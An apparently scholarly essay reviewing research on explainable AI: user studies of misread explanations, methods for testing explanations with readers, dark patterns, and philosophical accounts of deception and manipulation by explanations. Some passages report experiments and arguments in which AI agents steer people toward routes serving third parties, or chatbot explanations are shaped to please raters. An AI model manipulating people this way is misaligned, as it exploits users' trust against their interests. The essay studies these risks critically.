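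Some of the 128 tests were also weak. Thirteen papers did not report how many people took part, and several relied on two or three experts. According to Suh and colleagues, many papers only asked people whether they found the method explainable, or had them compare its explanation with an obviously worse one that contained grammatical or logical errors. Many recruited students to test tools meant for doctors or pilots.

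Researchers may have good reasons to leave out a user study. Nauta and colleagues collect several arguments for automated tests, which cost less than user studies and can compare thousands of versions of an explanation. But they also cite Doshi-Velez and Kim's argument that such tests work best once studies with people have shown that the kind of explanation is understandable.

Papers are an imperfect guide to how companies test the explanations in their products. A company may test its explanations thoroughly and publish nothing, or it may adopt a published method that nobody has tried on its customers. Ehsan and colleagues add that most explanation tools in use serve AI engineers rather than end users. Still, the audits show that a designer who takes a method from the literature cannot assume that anyone has tested it on readers.

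### Misreadings that are hard to foresee

Data scientists misread explanations too. *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) studied SHAP and InterpretML, two widely used tools that chart how much each feature counted. InterpretML builds models simple enough to plot one feature at a time. The researchers gave each of 11 data scientists at a large technology company one of the tools, a model, and census data that contained common faults. For example, they had changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, so that predicted income jumped at that age. One participant saw the jump on the chart and accepted it: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

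On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the 6 problems, even though the researchers counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as noticing. They still rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Some trusted the tools because they were public and popular.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. Depending on the chart, 1.9% to 5.6% could accurately describe what its scores measured, and about half did not understand the scores at all. The researchers showed roughly half of the participants charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants had less confidence in the model, so they had not ignored the charts altogether. But they rated the explanations as no less reasonable than the other participants did, and they were about as willing to deploy the model. Participants with more machine learning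 experience were more reluctant to deploy it. All participants were judging a model they had not built, and they might be more careful with their own.

Ehsan and colleagues compared 96 students on an AI course with 83 people who had no background in AI. Everyone watched videos of three robots crossing a field of boulders and a river of lava to fetch food. The robots made identical moves but explained them differently. One gave reasons in ordinary language, one only announced each move ("I will move right"), and one displayed numbers without labels. The numbers were the robot's estimates of how good each possible move was, but nobody told the participants that.

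The students ranked the robot with the numbers as harder to understand than the one that announced its moves, but also as more intelligent. *Explainability Pitfalls* (2021), which discusses the same study, reports that the AI group associated numbers with logical thinking even when they could not fully make sense of them. Some people without an AI background reasoned that a robot whose output they could not understand must be clever. The researchers had displayed the numbers in good faith and had not designed for either response.

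The evidence that both groups put too much faith in numbers comes mainly from their written comments. In the rankings, people without an AI background had less confidence in the robot with the numbers than in the other two. The participants also never had to decide whether to rely on a robot. Even so, the two groups misread the same display for different reasons, and designers usually belong to only one of the groups. Ehsan and colleagues note that developers tend to design explanations as if the users will be people like themselves.

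Readers can also understand an explanation correctly and still draw conclusions it does not support. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026, *Explanation Navigator*) interviewed nine people without training in machine learning about a program that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. One explanation was a set of curves showing how an applicant's score would change if a single feature, such as the rate of on-time payments, went up or down. All nine people read the curves correctly but assumed that the feature with the steepest curve had mattered most to the applicant's current score. That does not follow, because a curve shows the effect of changing a feature, not how much its current value contributed to the score.

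Feature weights led to a similar mistake. Four of the nine people saw that a feature had lowered the score and concluded that the applicant should increase that feature, although the weights don't show what an increase would do. Xuan and colleagues then presented three kinds of explanation side by side. Together these contained all the answers, but people often kept their first interpretation and treated the other explanations as confirming it.

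In an online experiment with 316 people, the researchers measured how common such mistakes are. Each person answered ten questions about either feature weights or curves. Six could not be answered from the explanation, so the correct response was "cannot tell from this explanation". People who saw feature weights without further help answered 67.6% of the answerable questions correctly but recognised only 28.7% of the unanswerable ones. Those who saw curves, also without further help, recognised 16.4%. Some may have guessed because a test question seems to call for an answer, but interviewees gave reasons for their mistaken conclusions.

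Other participants first practised with a chatbot that pointed out when an explanation could not answer a question and then supplied one that could. In the test, without the chatbot's help, they recognised 65.7% of the unanswerable questions about feature weights and 60.6% of those about curves. Their scores on the answerable questions rose, so they had not simply learned to choose "cannot tell" more often, which would have lowered those scores.

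### How to test an explanation

A thorough test has four steps, illustrated here with the program that labels photographs of cows. The designer first asks readers what they think the explanation shows. Some might think the tint marks where the program found the cow, when it marks whatever led the program to its label. Open questions can reveal such mistakes even if the designer did not anticipate them. The designer should also ask questions that the explanation cannot answer, as Xuan and colleagues recommend. For instance, the tint on one photograph does not show whether grass matters to the program's other decisions. A few people are enough to find the common mistakes. Xuan and colleagues stopped after nine interviews because the later ones had revealed nothing substantially new.

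The next step is forward simulation, in which readers predict how the program will label new photographs. The designer compares their predictions with those of people who saw no explanations. The photographs must include some that the program gets wrong, such as a cow on a beach. If the program labels 90% of the photographs correctly, people can predict 90% of its labels by naming the animal, without understanding the program.

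Readers can pass that test and still rely on the program badly, as the experiment with apartment prices showed. The third step therefore compares reliance in two groups that see the same labels, one with explanations and one without. The designer records how often each group follows right labels and how often it follows wrong ones. *Should We Trust (X)AI?* (2020) considers a group without explanations especially important when it is unclear whether explanations have any influence. Without that group, the designer might credit the explanations with good decisions that people would have made anyway.

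This comparison needs many more people than the interviews. Suppose people follow 60% of wrong labels, and the designer hopes explanations will reduce that to 50%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that change at the usual 5% significance level, the designer needs about 385 judgements of wrong labels in each group. If each person sees four wrong labels, each group needs nearly 100 people, and probably more, because one person's answers tend to resemble each other.

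Finally, the designer repeats the tests with the people who will use the system. In *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025) sort readers into developers, who debug a model; operators, such as doctors, who act on its output; validators, such as auditors; and subjects, such as patients, whom its decisions affect. These groups differ in how much they know about the technology and the field. An explanation that a doctor reads correctly may mislead a patient, so a designer who shows it to both has to test it with both.

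### What a pre-test with 14 people established

Before their 2019 experiment with cats and dogs, Nourani and colleagues checked that people would find the red boxes they had drawn sensible or senseless as intended. Fourteen people, eight of them familiar with machine learning, rated on a five-point scale how well the boxed areas distinguished the animal. A rating counted as a match if it was positive for a "strong" explanation or negative for a "weak" one, and a neutral rating counted as a miss. The researchers dropped or revised any image with less than 80% matches, and tested again until they had a strong and a weak version of each of the 40 photographs.

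If all 14 people rated an image, at least 12 had to agree with the intended quality. This standard was demanding for so small a test, and it worked, since new participants in the main experiment also rated the strong explanations as much more meaningful than the weak ones. Weak explanations then lowered people's estimates of the system's accuracy, and the researchers had good evidence that readers had found those explanations senseless.

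The pre-test covered only part of the first step, because participants were asked whether the boxes made sense but not what they took them to mean. They were not asked to predict the classifier's output or decide whether to accept a label. The pre-test also could not show whether the boxes were faithful, because there was no real classifier. These limits are not faults, since the pre-test was meant to prepare materials for an experiment that would measure the effect on readers.

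A designer with a real system could not simply copy the procedure, because redrawing an explanation that readers dislike would make it less faithful, and dropping it might hide something important. For example, an 80% rule would probably remove the cow program's tint over the grass, which is the only explanation that reveals the program's flaw.

Readers may also disagree far more when nobody has selected the explanations in advance. In *System Explanations* (Voorhees, 2021), six judges rated how comprehensible they found programs' reasons for deciding whether one text follows from another. Agreement was low, at about 0.4 on a scale where 1 is perfect. For more than half of the explanations, at least one judge chose good or very good while another chose poor or very poor, and 32 explanations received every rating from very poor to very good. An average rating would have hidden these disagreements,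 and a designer who asked only one judge could have reached almost any conclusion.

### Why satisfaction ratings are a poor substitute

Asking users whether they like an explanation or find it clear takes much less work than any of the four steps, but the answers can be misleading. In the online experiment by Xuan and colleagues, practice with the full chatbot more than doubled the share of unanswerable questions that people recognised, but did not detectably change their ratings of how easy the explanation was to understand. Another group used a version of the chatbot that pointed out the explanation's limits without offering an alternative. When the explanation used feature weights, this group understood it better than people who had no help but rated it as less detailed, probably because they had become more aware of what was missing. A designer who relied on those ratings would have chosen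 the version that people understood less well.

*A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users* (2024) summarises Rong and colleagues' survey of user studies, which found that explanations are effective at making people believe they understand a system. That belief can be wrong, as it was for many of the people who saw badly placed highlights in the experiment by Baer and colleagues. Rong and colleagues also warn that when a good explanation reveals a model's weaknesses, users may give the explanation a low rating because they dislike the model.

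Ratings can therefore penalise faithful explanations. Nauta and colleagues report the objection that user studies in general favour simple explanations close to what people expect over those that better reflect the model. The objection applies more strongly to ratings than to forward simulation. For example, users might rate the tint over the grass poorly but still use it to predict the model's output correctly.

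People's confidence is some evidence of their understanding. In the survey of data scientists by Kaur and colleagues, those who were more confident that they understood the charts also read them more accurately (r = .49). But that correlation is for questions such as which feature ranked third on the chart, and very few of the same people could explain what the scores meant.

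## Misleading explanations: intent, indifference and honest mistakes

A company that judges its explanations by satisfaction ratings can end up selling explanations that customers like but misread. Whether the company has wronged anyone seems to depend on what it knew and what it wanted. For example, a team might make a program that checks photographs of roofs for storm damage, which surveyors use to decide whether an insurer should pay for repairs. In sales demonstrations, customers prefer a version that highlights the regions that most influenced the program's result, so the team adds the highlights but never tests what surveyors conclude from them. Some surveyors assume that the highlights mark all the damage and stop looking at the rest of the roof.

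The highlights may be faithful and nobody has lied, but some surveyors now believe something false, and a homeowner may lose money because of it. Different authors would call this deception, manipulation or an honest mistake.

### Explanations designed to mislead

In 2010 Harry Brignull coined the term "dark pattern" for an interface carefully built to trick its users. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to explanations in *Dark Patterns of Explainability, Transparency, and User Control for Intelligent Systems*. They describe dark patterns as interfaces that "purposefully deceive users for the benefit of other parties" and give examples in five categories.

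| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Nagging | Clicking "Why was this recommended to me?" on an advertisement also opens the advertiser's page |
| Obstruction | The explanation runs to many pages of technical language |
| Sneaking | A maps app justifies a route by the shops it passes |
| Interface interference | An investment app preselects "hide explanations" for new users |
| Forced action | A shop gives its reasons for a recommendation only after the customer places an order |

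The researchers invented these examples to provoke discussion, so they don't show how common such designs are. Some also fit the definition poorly. For example, a shop that withholds its reasons until after the order obstructs its customers, but it doesn't necessarily make them believe anything false.

Chromik and colleagues also admit that designers cannot always avoid creating what looks like a dark pattern. Many models use hundreds of variables. An explanation that lists them all is so long that people skip it, while one that lists only a few may give a distorted picture. Either could be a dark pattern, yet the designer has to choose a length somewhere between them. We therefore cannot tell from an explanation's length whether anyone meant to deceive.

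A provider can also mislead people with a technically correct explanation. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, 2023) describes how different methods often explain the same decision differently, and how even a single method may offer several explanations. A bank that refuses a woman a loan might truthfully be able to say that she would have received it with a higher income, and also that she would have received it if she had been a man. If the bank deliberately gives only the first explanation, she has no reason to suspect discrimination. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2026) calls such explanations cherry-picked. It also gives the hypothetical example of a carmaker that blames a self-driving car's accident on poor road conditions, which may have been real, and leaves out the car's delayed braking.

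Providers might give misleading explanations to avoid liability, promote their beliefs or make money. They are more tempted to do so when their interests conflict with the reader's. Engineers who debug their own company's model benefit from comparing several explanations. But in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue that most situations in which people ask for explanations are adversarial, as when a rejected applicant wants to challenge a bank.

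Goethals and colleagues accuse only providers who knowingly choose an explanation that serves themselves, not those who fail the user by accident, although the applicant would receive the same explanation in both cases. They also cite research suggesting that most developers choose between conflicting explanations by arbitrary rules such as personal preference. These developers aren't hiding anything, but they don't consider the applicant when they choose.

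An experiment with 50 people suggests how far explanations can steer someone without stating anything false. In *Rethinking Explainable AI*, Masters, Gallagher and colleagues (2025) asked participants to choose between routes on a map showing each route's travel time, then to choose again after seeing an AI agent's recommendation. The agents promoted routes that served someone else's interests, such as those of a shop owner who wants passing traffic, and these routes were typically longer.

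Forty-four of the 50 people changed their minds at least once. One of the two most persuasive agents gave long, true explanations that added nothing useful, and the other compared its route only with worse ones. Each succeeded more than 43% of the time. Another agent, which ranked the routes by speed in a table and gave no explanation, succeeded 10.7% of the time. That gap probably overstates the effect of the explanations, because the table also made the faster routes easier to spot.

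### Harm that nobody foresaw

Ehsan and Riedl's *Explainability Pitfalls* is concerned with designers who, unlike the designers of these agents, do not foresee the effects of their explanations. It defines pitfalls as "unanticipated negative downstream effects" of adding explanations, which can arise even when nobody intends to manipulate anyone. Its example is the robot whose unlabelled numbers made it seem intelligent. If a company read about that result and added meaningless numbers to its own product to win trust, it would be using a dark pattern, even if the two displays looked identical.

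Ehsan and Riedl argue that a pitfall may become detectable only after people have used the explanation and behaved in ways the designer did not expect. They do not think this excuses designers, who they say should be aware that pitfalls exist. Their position is reasonable because people can try an explanation before its release. The roof team could not have worked out the surveyors' mistake at a desk, but a few interviews would probably have revealed it.

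The boundary with dark patterns is less clear than the definition suggests. Ehsan and Riedl describe dark patterns as deliberate attempts to trick users, and consider "unintentional dark patterns" a contradiction in terms. But they also say the intention can come from bad incentives, such as putting a product's growth ahead of responsible conduct. By that standard, the roof team might have created a dark pattern, since it added the highlights to please customers, even though nobody on the team wanted to trick a surveyor.

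Tekkesinoglu (2026), in *When Explanations Deceive*, accepts that deception can be unintentional, and traces it to the limits of explanation methods and to human factors such as cognitive biases. Intentional deception works through fabrication, concealment or manipulation. Between the two is a grey area in which designers know a method's limitations and wilfully ignore or exploit them. Auditors and regulators then find it hard to distinguish strategic misuse from a good-faith choice of method.

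Whether deception requires intent depends partly on how one uses the word. In everyday speech a mirage can deceive a traveller, but philosophers usually reserve "deceive" for causing a false belief on purpose. The everyday sense is useful to an auditor, who can measure what surveyors believe much more easily than what the team intended. It also reflects the surveyors' position, since they are equally wrong whatever the team intended.

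But "deception" is also an accusation. Almost any explanation will mislead somebody, so if deception did not require intent, almost every designer would be a deceiver, even one who had tested carefully. It is clearer to call the roof highlights misleading, which describes their effect, and to call the team deceptive only if it wanted surveyors to believe something false. Neither word settles how to judge a team that learns about the mistake and keeps the highlights because they sell. That team would be just as happy if surveyors read the highlights correctly, but it does not care enough to change anything.

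### Manipulation by true information

Manipulation may be a better word for this, because it does not require a false belief. Wang (2022), in *Transparency as Manipulation?*, argues that even accurate disclosure can manipulate. The main example is the FICO score, which more than 90% of American lenders use to judge borrowers. The public can find out what kinds of information the score depends on, such as whether people pay their bills on time. According to Klenk (2023), in *Algorithmic Transparency and Manipulation*, the argument runs as follows:

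1. Disclosure shows people how a good borrower is supposed to behave.
2. People come to see these norms as natural and stop asking whether the score is fair.
3. Lenders profit, because they can charge interest to disciplined borrowers who are less likely to default.
4. Exploiting people's weaknesses for one's own ends, where power is unequal, is manipulation.

Klenk agrees that transparency can manipulate people but rejects this argument for that claim. Klenk objects that following norms is an ordinary human trait. It can make people less critical whether or not someone powerful benefits, so it is odd to call it a weakness only when power is unequal. Klenk also argues that any unfairness lies in the score itself. Disclosure may fail to free borrowers from an unfair system, but it does not harm them further, and there is no evidence that they would challenge a secret score sooner.

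A further objection is that exploiting a weakness is not enough to make something manipulation, even on the theory Wang borrows from Susser and colleagues. They hold that manipulation has to be hidden. A manager who openly threatens to ruin an employee's career exploits a vulnerability but, on their theory, does not manipulate the employee.

This last objection is the most convincing. The argument about harm is weaker, because someone can take unfair advantage of people without leaving them worse off than before. If disclosure delays a challenge to an unfair score, it also prolongs the unfairness, but neither author has evidence about whether disclosure causes such delays. In a later reply to another critic, Wang maintains that society has a moral duty to care about this kind of manipulation.

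Klenk's criticism also applies only to accurate disclosure, because Klenk accepts that false or misleading information could lead to exploitation but sets such cases aside. Wang's account may therefore suit the roof highlights better than it suits the FICO score. The experiments with empty explanations suggest a real weakness, since people can feel they understand a system after reading something that explains nothing. A company that knew this and added highlights to take advantage of it would be exploiting its customers in a fairly ordinary sense, but the roof team did not know it.

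### Influence without concern for reasons

Klenk instead focuses on how the influencer chose the method. In the "indifference view", influence is manipulative if the influencer aims to have an effect on someone but does not choose the method in order to reveal reasons to that person. A politician might put a picture of foreign-looking people in an advertisement because it will stir up racial hatred, not because it shows voters any reason to vote one way or the other. This is manipulation even if the picture is genuine and no voter forms a false belief about it.

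The same test applies to explanations. Suppose a company can explain its algorithm in text or in a video. It manipulates users if it chooses the video to win their favour, but not if it chooses the video because it expects them to learn more that way. In another of Klenk's examples, which is close to the roof team's case, developers include an explanation feature simply because their software library offers it.

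Whether an explanation is manipulative depends on the motive for choosing a particular method, not on the motive for being transparent or on the result. Someone who aims only at an effect is a manipulator even if they happen to inform people, and manipulation can also benefit the person it influences. A sincere attempt to reveal reasons is not manipulation, even if it fails.

Motives are hard to identify in a company, where an engineer may want to inform surveyors and a sales manager may want to impress them. Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, therefore suggests looking at what a design is for. A website that makes subscriptions hard to cancel functions to keep customers locked in, even if no employee intended that. In an earlier chapter, *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, Klenk starts from the person affected and argues that technology without intentions can manipulate people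 if an injustice explains their behavior. On this view, surveyors would not have to prove anyone's motive, but they would have to show that the untested highlights were an injustice.

### Which verdict fits the roof team

Each account gives a verdict on the team, but in every case some further fact could change it.

| Account | Verdict on the facts so far | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Dark patterns (Chromik and colleagues) | Not a dark pattern, because nobody set out to deceive | The team wanted surveyors to overestimate what the highlights show |
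| Pitfalls (*Explainability Pitfalls*) | A pitfall, if the misreading does harm | The team foresaw the harm, or put growth ahead of responsible conduct |
| Degrees of intent (Tekkesinoglu) | Unintentional deception | The team knew the limits of highlighting and ignored them |
| Exploited vulnerability (Wang) | Probably not manipulative | The company used a known weakness of its customers for its own gain |
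| Indifference (Klenk) | Manipulative, if the team cared only that customers liked the highlights | The team chose them because it thought they would inform surveyors |

The last row depends on what "because customers like them" means. One team might assume that surveyors like the highlights because the highlights help them, and would remove the highlights if it learned otherwise. Another might keep them as long as they helped sell the product. If neither team runs a test, surveyors will misread both products in the same way, but only the second team manipulates surveyors in Klenk's sense. This would still be manipulation if the second team had run a test, found that every surveyor read the highlights correctly, and kept them only for the sales.

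Failing to test is therefore some evidence of indifference, but it isn't what makes the team manipulative. People who want to inform others usually want to know whether they have succeeded. But the team may have had no budget for a test, or may have assumed that whoever developed the highlighting method had tested it. The audits of published research suggest that this assumption would often be wrong, but it could be sincere.

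The sincere team may be careless even though it neither deceives nor manipulates anyone. It is careless if it fails to take a reasonable precaution against a risk it ought to have known about. How careless it was depends on how easily it could have learned of the risk, how much harm a misreading could do, and how much a check would have cost. A team that added highlights in 2010 had little research on the risk to consult, whereas a team adding them now can read dozens of experiments in which people misunderstood explanations or relied on them too much. A few interviews also cost little compared with an unrepaired roof. The team would be blameless if it had interviewed a sensible range of surveyors and none of them had made the mistake.

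Carelessness and indifference can occur separately, and it is not obvious which is worse. Masters and colleagues cite a ranking of dishonesty that runs, from least to most serious, through half-truths, withholding information, "bullshit" and lies. Bullshit usually means talk by someone who does not care whether it is true, so the ranking places not caring about the truth as worse than deliberately telling half of it. This suggests that a team that would sell any highlights customers liked might deserve more blame than a bank that cherry-picks a true explanation. That seems wrong if the bank is hiding discrimination, so the harm has to be considered as well as the state of mind.

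### Whether the indifference view covers too much

Much ordinary communication aims at an effect without aiming to reveal reasons. A doctor speaks calmly to soothe a frightened patient, and a teacher tells a joke to keep the class awake. Neither the voice nor the joke gives anyone a reason to believe or do anything, so both seem to count as manipulation. Many harmless features of an explanation would too, such as a shade of orange that a designer chose for its looks.

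Explanations that companies give to comply with the law raise a similar problem. Klenk lists compliance among the motives that can make transparency manipulative. Suppose a bank that cares only about avoiding a fine copies a clear and helpful letter from its regulator's template. The bank seems to manipulate its customers, because it did not choose the wording to inform them. But the regulator did choose the wording for that purpose. Whether the bank manipulates anyone then depends on whose aim counts, which Klenk leaves open.

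Explanations from language models may be the hardest case. Kim and colleagues trace these models' habit of explaining their answers to training on people's ratings. If the explanations take their form because raters liked them, their function is to please, and almost every chatbot explanation could be manipulative. Raters may like explanations that give them good reasons, which would weaken this argument, but they may also like fluent ones that don't. Klenk acknowledges that it is still hard to avoid classifying generative AI as manipulative too broadly.

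The worry about chatbots is partly independent of that classification. *The Risk of Manipulation and Deception in sXAI* (Alpsancar and Klenk, 2026) argues that explanations can protect people from manipulation by AI, but that conversational, human-like explanations may persuade people even when they are inadequate. Skilled users with a "healthy distrust" can ask for the explanation they need, but this takes effort that AI is supposed to save. In the route experiment, however, an agent that flattered people in a conversational style succeeded only 18% of the time, far less often than the agent that gave long, impersonal explanations. The flattery was crude, so a subtler agent might have done better.

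Klenk can narrow the view in two ways. One is to allow mixed motives. The aim of revealing reasons need not be the only or even the main motive, as long as it influences the choice and would still do so if circumstances changed somewhat. A doctor who would drop the calm voice if it kept the patient from understanding the diagnosis would probably pass this test. The teacher's joke might pass too, if its purpose is to keep students alert enough to follow an argument. It is harder to see how the shade of orange could pass, unless every harmless choice counts as part of a larger attempt to inform.

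The other is to separate manipulation from wrongdoing. Klenk defines manipulation only by the influencer's motives, but the consequences and the vulnerability of the people affected can still matter to whether it is wrong. The orange highlights could then be manipulative but acceptable. This answers the objection but makes the label "manipulative" less useful. Klenk leaves open what makes manipulative transparency wrong, so showing that the roof team manipulated surveyors would not be enough to show that it wronged them.

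The view is more useful as a guide for investigators. Klenk suggests comparing the method a provider chose with the available alternatives, some of which would have revealed more. Suppose the roof team had also built a plainer display that showed surveyors which parts of the roof the program could not assess, and customers in the demonstrations had liked it less. If the team chose the highlights despite knowing that surveyors understood the plainer display better, it could no longer plausibly claim to have been trying to inform them.

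## What designers owe the people who read their explanations

The roof team may have been careless in never asking surveyors what they took the highlights to mean. That criticism assumes the team had a duty to ask. More generally, designers would have a duty to find out how the intended readers understand an explanation before supplying it.

This duty applies only to teams that supply explanations. A team whose program reports only "damage" or "no damage" has no explanation to test, although it may owe homeowners one for other reasons. The duty requires only reasonable steps to catch misreadings, not that a team catch every one. Defenders of the duty can appeal to harm, to readers' autonomy, to what a designer vouches for, and to who gets the blame when something goes wrong, but these arguments do not all support the same kind of test.

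### Preventing harm

The argument from harm runs as follows:

1. Some readers will probably misunderstand an explanation that nobody has tested.
2. Their mistakes can seriously harm them or other people.
3. A test has a fair chance of revealing the misunderstanding in time for the designer to correct it.
4. The test costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent.
5. People who can prevent serious, foreseeable harm at a reasonable cost should do so.

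Suppose interviews with surveyors would cost the roof team $20,000. Suppose also that surveyors use the program on 50,000 roofs a year, and that one roof in 1,000 goes unrepaired because someone misread the highlights, which costs the homeowner $10,000. Misreadings then cost homeowners $500,000 a year, so the interviews are worth paying for if they have more than a 4% chance of preventing one year's damage. If the program recommended films instead, a misreading might only lead someone to watch a dull film, and the fourth premise could easily be false.

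Jin, Zheng and Hamarneh (2025), in *Making Power Explicable in AI*, compare calling a model explainable without testing the claim to calling it accurate without measuring its accuracy. Both fall short of ordinary engineering standards. Their own experience supports the third premise. In the study of neurosurgeons and brain scans described earlier, the researchers learned of two problems by talking to the surgeons who were meant to use the heat maps. One surgeon said the maps were like answering the question of what makes a car move by colouring parts of the dashboard red, when a useful answer would have been to press the accelerator. Another was satisfied with an explanation and ready to trust the prediction beside it, which was wrong.

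Even if explanations make little difference to accuracy on average, a designer cannot conclude that harm from a particular one is unforeseeable. Its effect may differ from the average, and a designer who has not tested it cannot know whether to expect harm or benefit.

The argument only supports testing how explanations affect people's decisions, not their beliefs. If surveyors overlook less damage with the highlights than without them, the highlights do no net harm, even if half the surveyors misunderstand them.

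### Letting people decide for themselves

Misunderstanding matters more directly if the purpose of an explanation is to let people make up their own minds. *Does Explainable AI Have Moral Value?* (Brand and Nannini, 2023) describes a bank employee who approves whatever an opaque program recommends. The employee can give no better reason than "the AI said so" and is acting as the program's instrument. With an explanation, the employee can compare the program's reasons with the bank's principles, then adopt or reject them. Brand and Nannini add that this works only if the explanation truthfully shows how the program reached its result.

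It also works only if the employee understands the explanation. A surveyor who thinks the highlights mark all the damage will stop inspecting, assuming the rest of the roof is sound, though nobody has established that. This is a bad reason to stop, and it did not come from the program.

Brand and Nannini probably go too far when they treat reliance on an opaque system as a loss of agency. Someone can reasonably trust a thermometer because thermometers are usually right. Misleading explanations look worse by comparison, because a surveyor who misreads the highlights believes they have judged the roof for themselves, whereas one who sees no explanation knows they are relying on the program's record.

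Medical ethicists have long debated a similar problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, people typically consider consent sufficiently informed when a competent patient has received full disclosure, understands all of it and agrees voluntarily. Yet studies find that clinical research participants' understanding varies and is often poor. Millum and Bromwich (2021), in *Informed Consent*, point out that on the standard view these participants did not give valid consent. Dougherty (2020), in *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding*, notes that if patients must understand what doctors disclose, malpractice is widespread, and that if no practical reform could ensure they do, insisting on it would rule out valuable treatment and research.

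Bromwich and Millum (2013) avoid this result by separating the disclosure requirement from the understanding requirement, so consent can be valid even when the patient has not understood everything the doctor had to disclose. Disclosure prevents one person from controlling another's choice by withholding information. In 1963, doctors at the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital in Brooklyn injected patients with live cancer cells without telling them what the cells were. That would have been wrong however well the patients understood everything else. The understanding requirement is narrower, and Millum and Bromwich argue in *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* that people must understand that they are giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what they are being asked to agree to. They analyse shared understanding as successful communication, meaning the overlap between what the speaker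 conveys and what the listener takes the speaker to convey.

Each position implies a different duty for the roof team. The team would only have to describe the highlights accurately if honest disclosure were enough, but if full understanding were necessary, every surveyor would have to grasp everything on the screen, which no test could guarantee. The intermediate view requires the team and the surveyors to agree on what the highlights mean. Communication failed by this standard, because the team meant "these regions most influenced the result" and some surveyors understood "this is all the damage". The intermediate standard suits explanations best because designers can meet it and can use a few interviews to check whether they have.

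The comparison with consent is imperfect because consent makes permissible something that would otherwise violate a person's rights, while a surveyor who reads an explanation gives up no rights. A misunderstood explanation is therefore less serious in itself than misunderstood consent. But a doctor can ask a patient to repeat the plan in their own words and correct any mistakes. Designers never meet most of their readers, so they have to test a sample of them this way in advance. Kim and Routledge, in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, also warn against treating informed consent as a single, completed transaction. Designers likewise need to repeat their tests, because the results go out of date when the model or its users change.

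### Vouching for the reason

Someone who says "the road is closed because the river has flooded" vouches that the river has flooded. A designer who gives a reason for a program's result likewise invites people to rely on that reason, and should have grounds for thinking they can. The designer vouches at least that the reason is really why the program gave the result and that the intended readers can understand it. Tests with readers can show whether they understand the reason, but not whether it is the real one.

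Robbins doubts that designers can vouch that an explanation gives an opaque hiring program's actual reason when a separate method produced the explanation. He compares this to asking outsiders to work out why a hiring committee chose someone without letting them speak to the committee. If he is right, designers could not justify presenting such an explanation as the program's reason, however many readers they interviewed.

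The designer could add a disclaimer, such as a note that the highlights are only approximate. This reduces what the designer vouches for only if readers notice and understand it, so the designer has to test that too. How much readers can expect from an explanation also depends on the setting. Few people treat "because you watched a thriller" as a guarantee, but a surveyor who pays for professional software can reasonably expect more.

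### Who gets the blame

Explanations can make people appear to have more control than they do. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) focuses mainly on the people whom algorithms judge, such as loan applicants. An explanation of what would have changed the result seems to give the applicant control over the next one, so others may hold the applicant responsible if the next application also fails. But someone who learns that they lacked collateral may have no way to get any. Lima and colleagues also worry that designers will exploit this impression of control to distance themselves from decisions, a practice known as agency laundering.

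The same can happen to professionals who use the system, because they are closest to the harm. Suppose a physician accepts a wrong diagnosis from a program that highlighted bone instead of lung. The manufacturer might reply that the physician could have seen the error. But in the trial by Jabbour and colleagues, such highlights did little to protect clinicians from biased predictions, so missing the error was normal for trained people using that kind of display. It is unfair to blame someone for missing an error that few competent readers would catch, and only a test with such readers can show whether they would catch it.

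Lima and colleagues have less evidence that explanations shift blame. They cite studies in which people blamed algorithms for harm, including one in which people blamed algorithms and human judges about equally for bail decisions. These studies did not test whether adding an explanation changed whom people blamed. The argument about fairness does not depend on whether blame has shifted yet. A designer who expects users to catch the system's errors needs evidence that they can.

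### If people have a right to an explanation

A duty to test explanations first might seem to give designers an excuse for delay. If people have a right to an explanation, they arguably shouldn't have to wait for test results, and it arguably shouldn't matter whether the explanation improves their reliance on the system.

Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2021) argues in detail for such a right. It begins with Josef K., who is arrested and executed in Kafka's *The Trial* without learning the charge. In a milder, real case, teachers in Washington, D.C., lost their jobs partly because of scores from a complex, proprietary model and could find nobody to explain why. Vredenburgh holds that a constraint on decision-makers amounts to a right if it protects an important and widely shared interest that is under threat, does so better than the alternatives, and imposes a tolerable burden.

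People have an interest in "informed self-advocacy", which includes having a say in the rules, adjusting their behaviour to meet them, and challenging mistakes or unfairness. It matters most in hierarchical institutions that people cannot avoid, such as courts, welfare offices and much of the labour market. People often need more than evidence of unfairness to challenge it. Kyle Behm was rejected for a series of jobs and learned from a friend that he had scored "red" on a personality test. His father, a retired lawyer, saw possible discrimination and filed a complaint. Most applicants would not know what the score meant or why an employer might consider it relevant.

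None of this depends on reliance, because a rejected applicant has no advice to follow or ignore. *Hidden Risks* (2025) identifies another benefit of this kind. Explanations can prevent some, but not all, of the "hermeneutic harm" that people suffer when they cannot make sense of something important that has happened to them.

The right nevertheless gives designers a reason to test whether people can use their explanations. *The Right to Explanation* requires explanations to be both true and intelligible, since people cannot use an explanation they do not understand, and a false one may lead them to change their behaviour without benefit. Vredenburgh proposes that institutions explain their general rules and provide free experts to help people apply them. For example, an Australian program wrongly accused welfare recipients of owing money because it assumed that they earned their income evenly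 across the year. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people with seasonal work could challenge their debts without knowing how the program had processed their individual cases. If a test shows that people cannot use an explanation in this way, they still have a right to one, and the institution has to improve it or provide someone who can help.

*Normative vs Pragmatic* (Eiband, Schneider and Buschek, 2018) describes a weaker right, which entitles people only to the option of a full explanation, perhaps on a separate help page that few will open. On this view, the explanation need not be easy to use. The paper contrasts this with a pragmatic view, which favours short explanations that help people during a task, and suggests treating the option as a minimum and building usable explanations on top of it. A help page might be enough for journalists and lawyers, but it would do little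 for an applicant without expert help.

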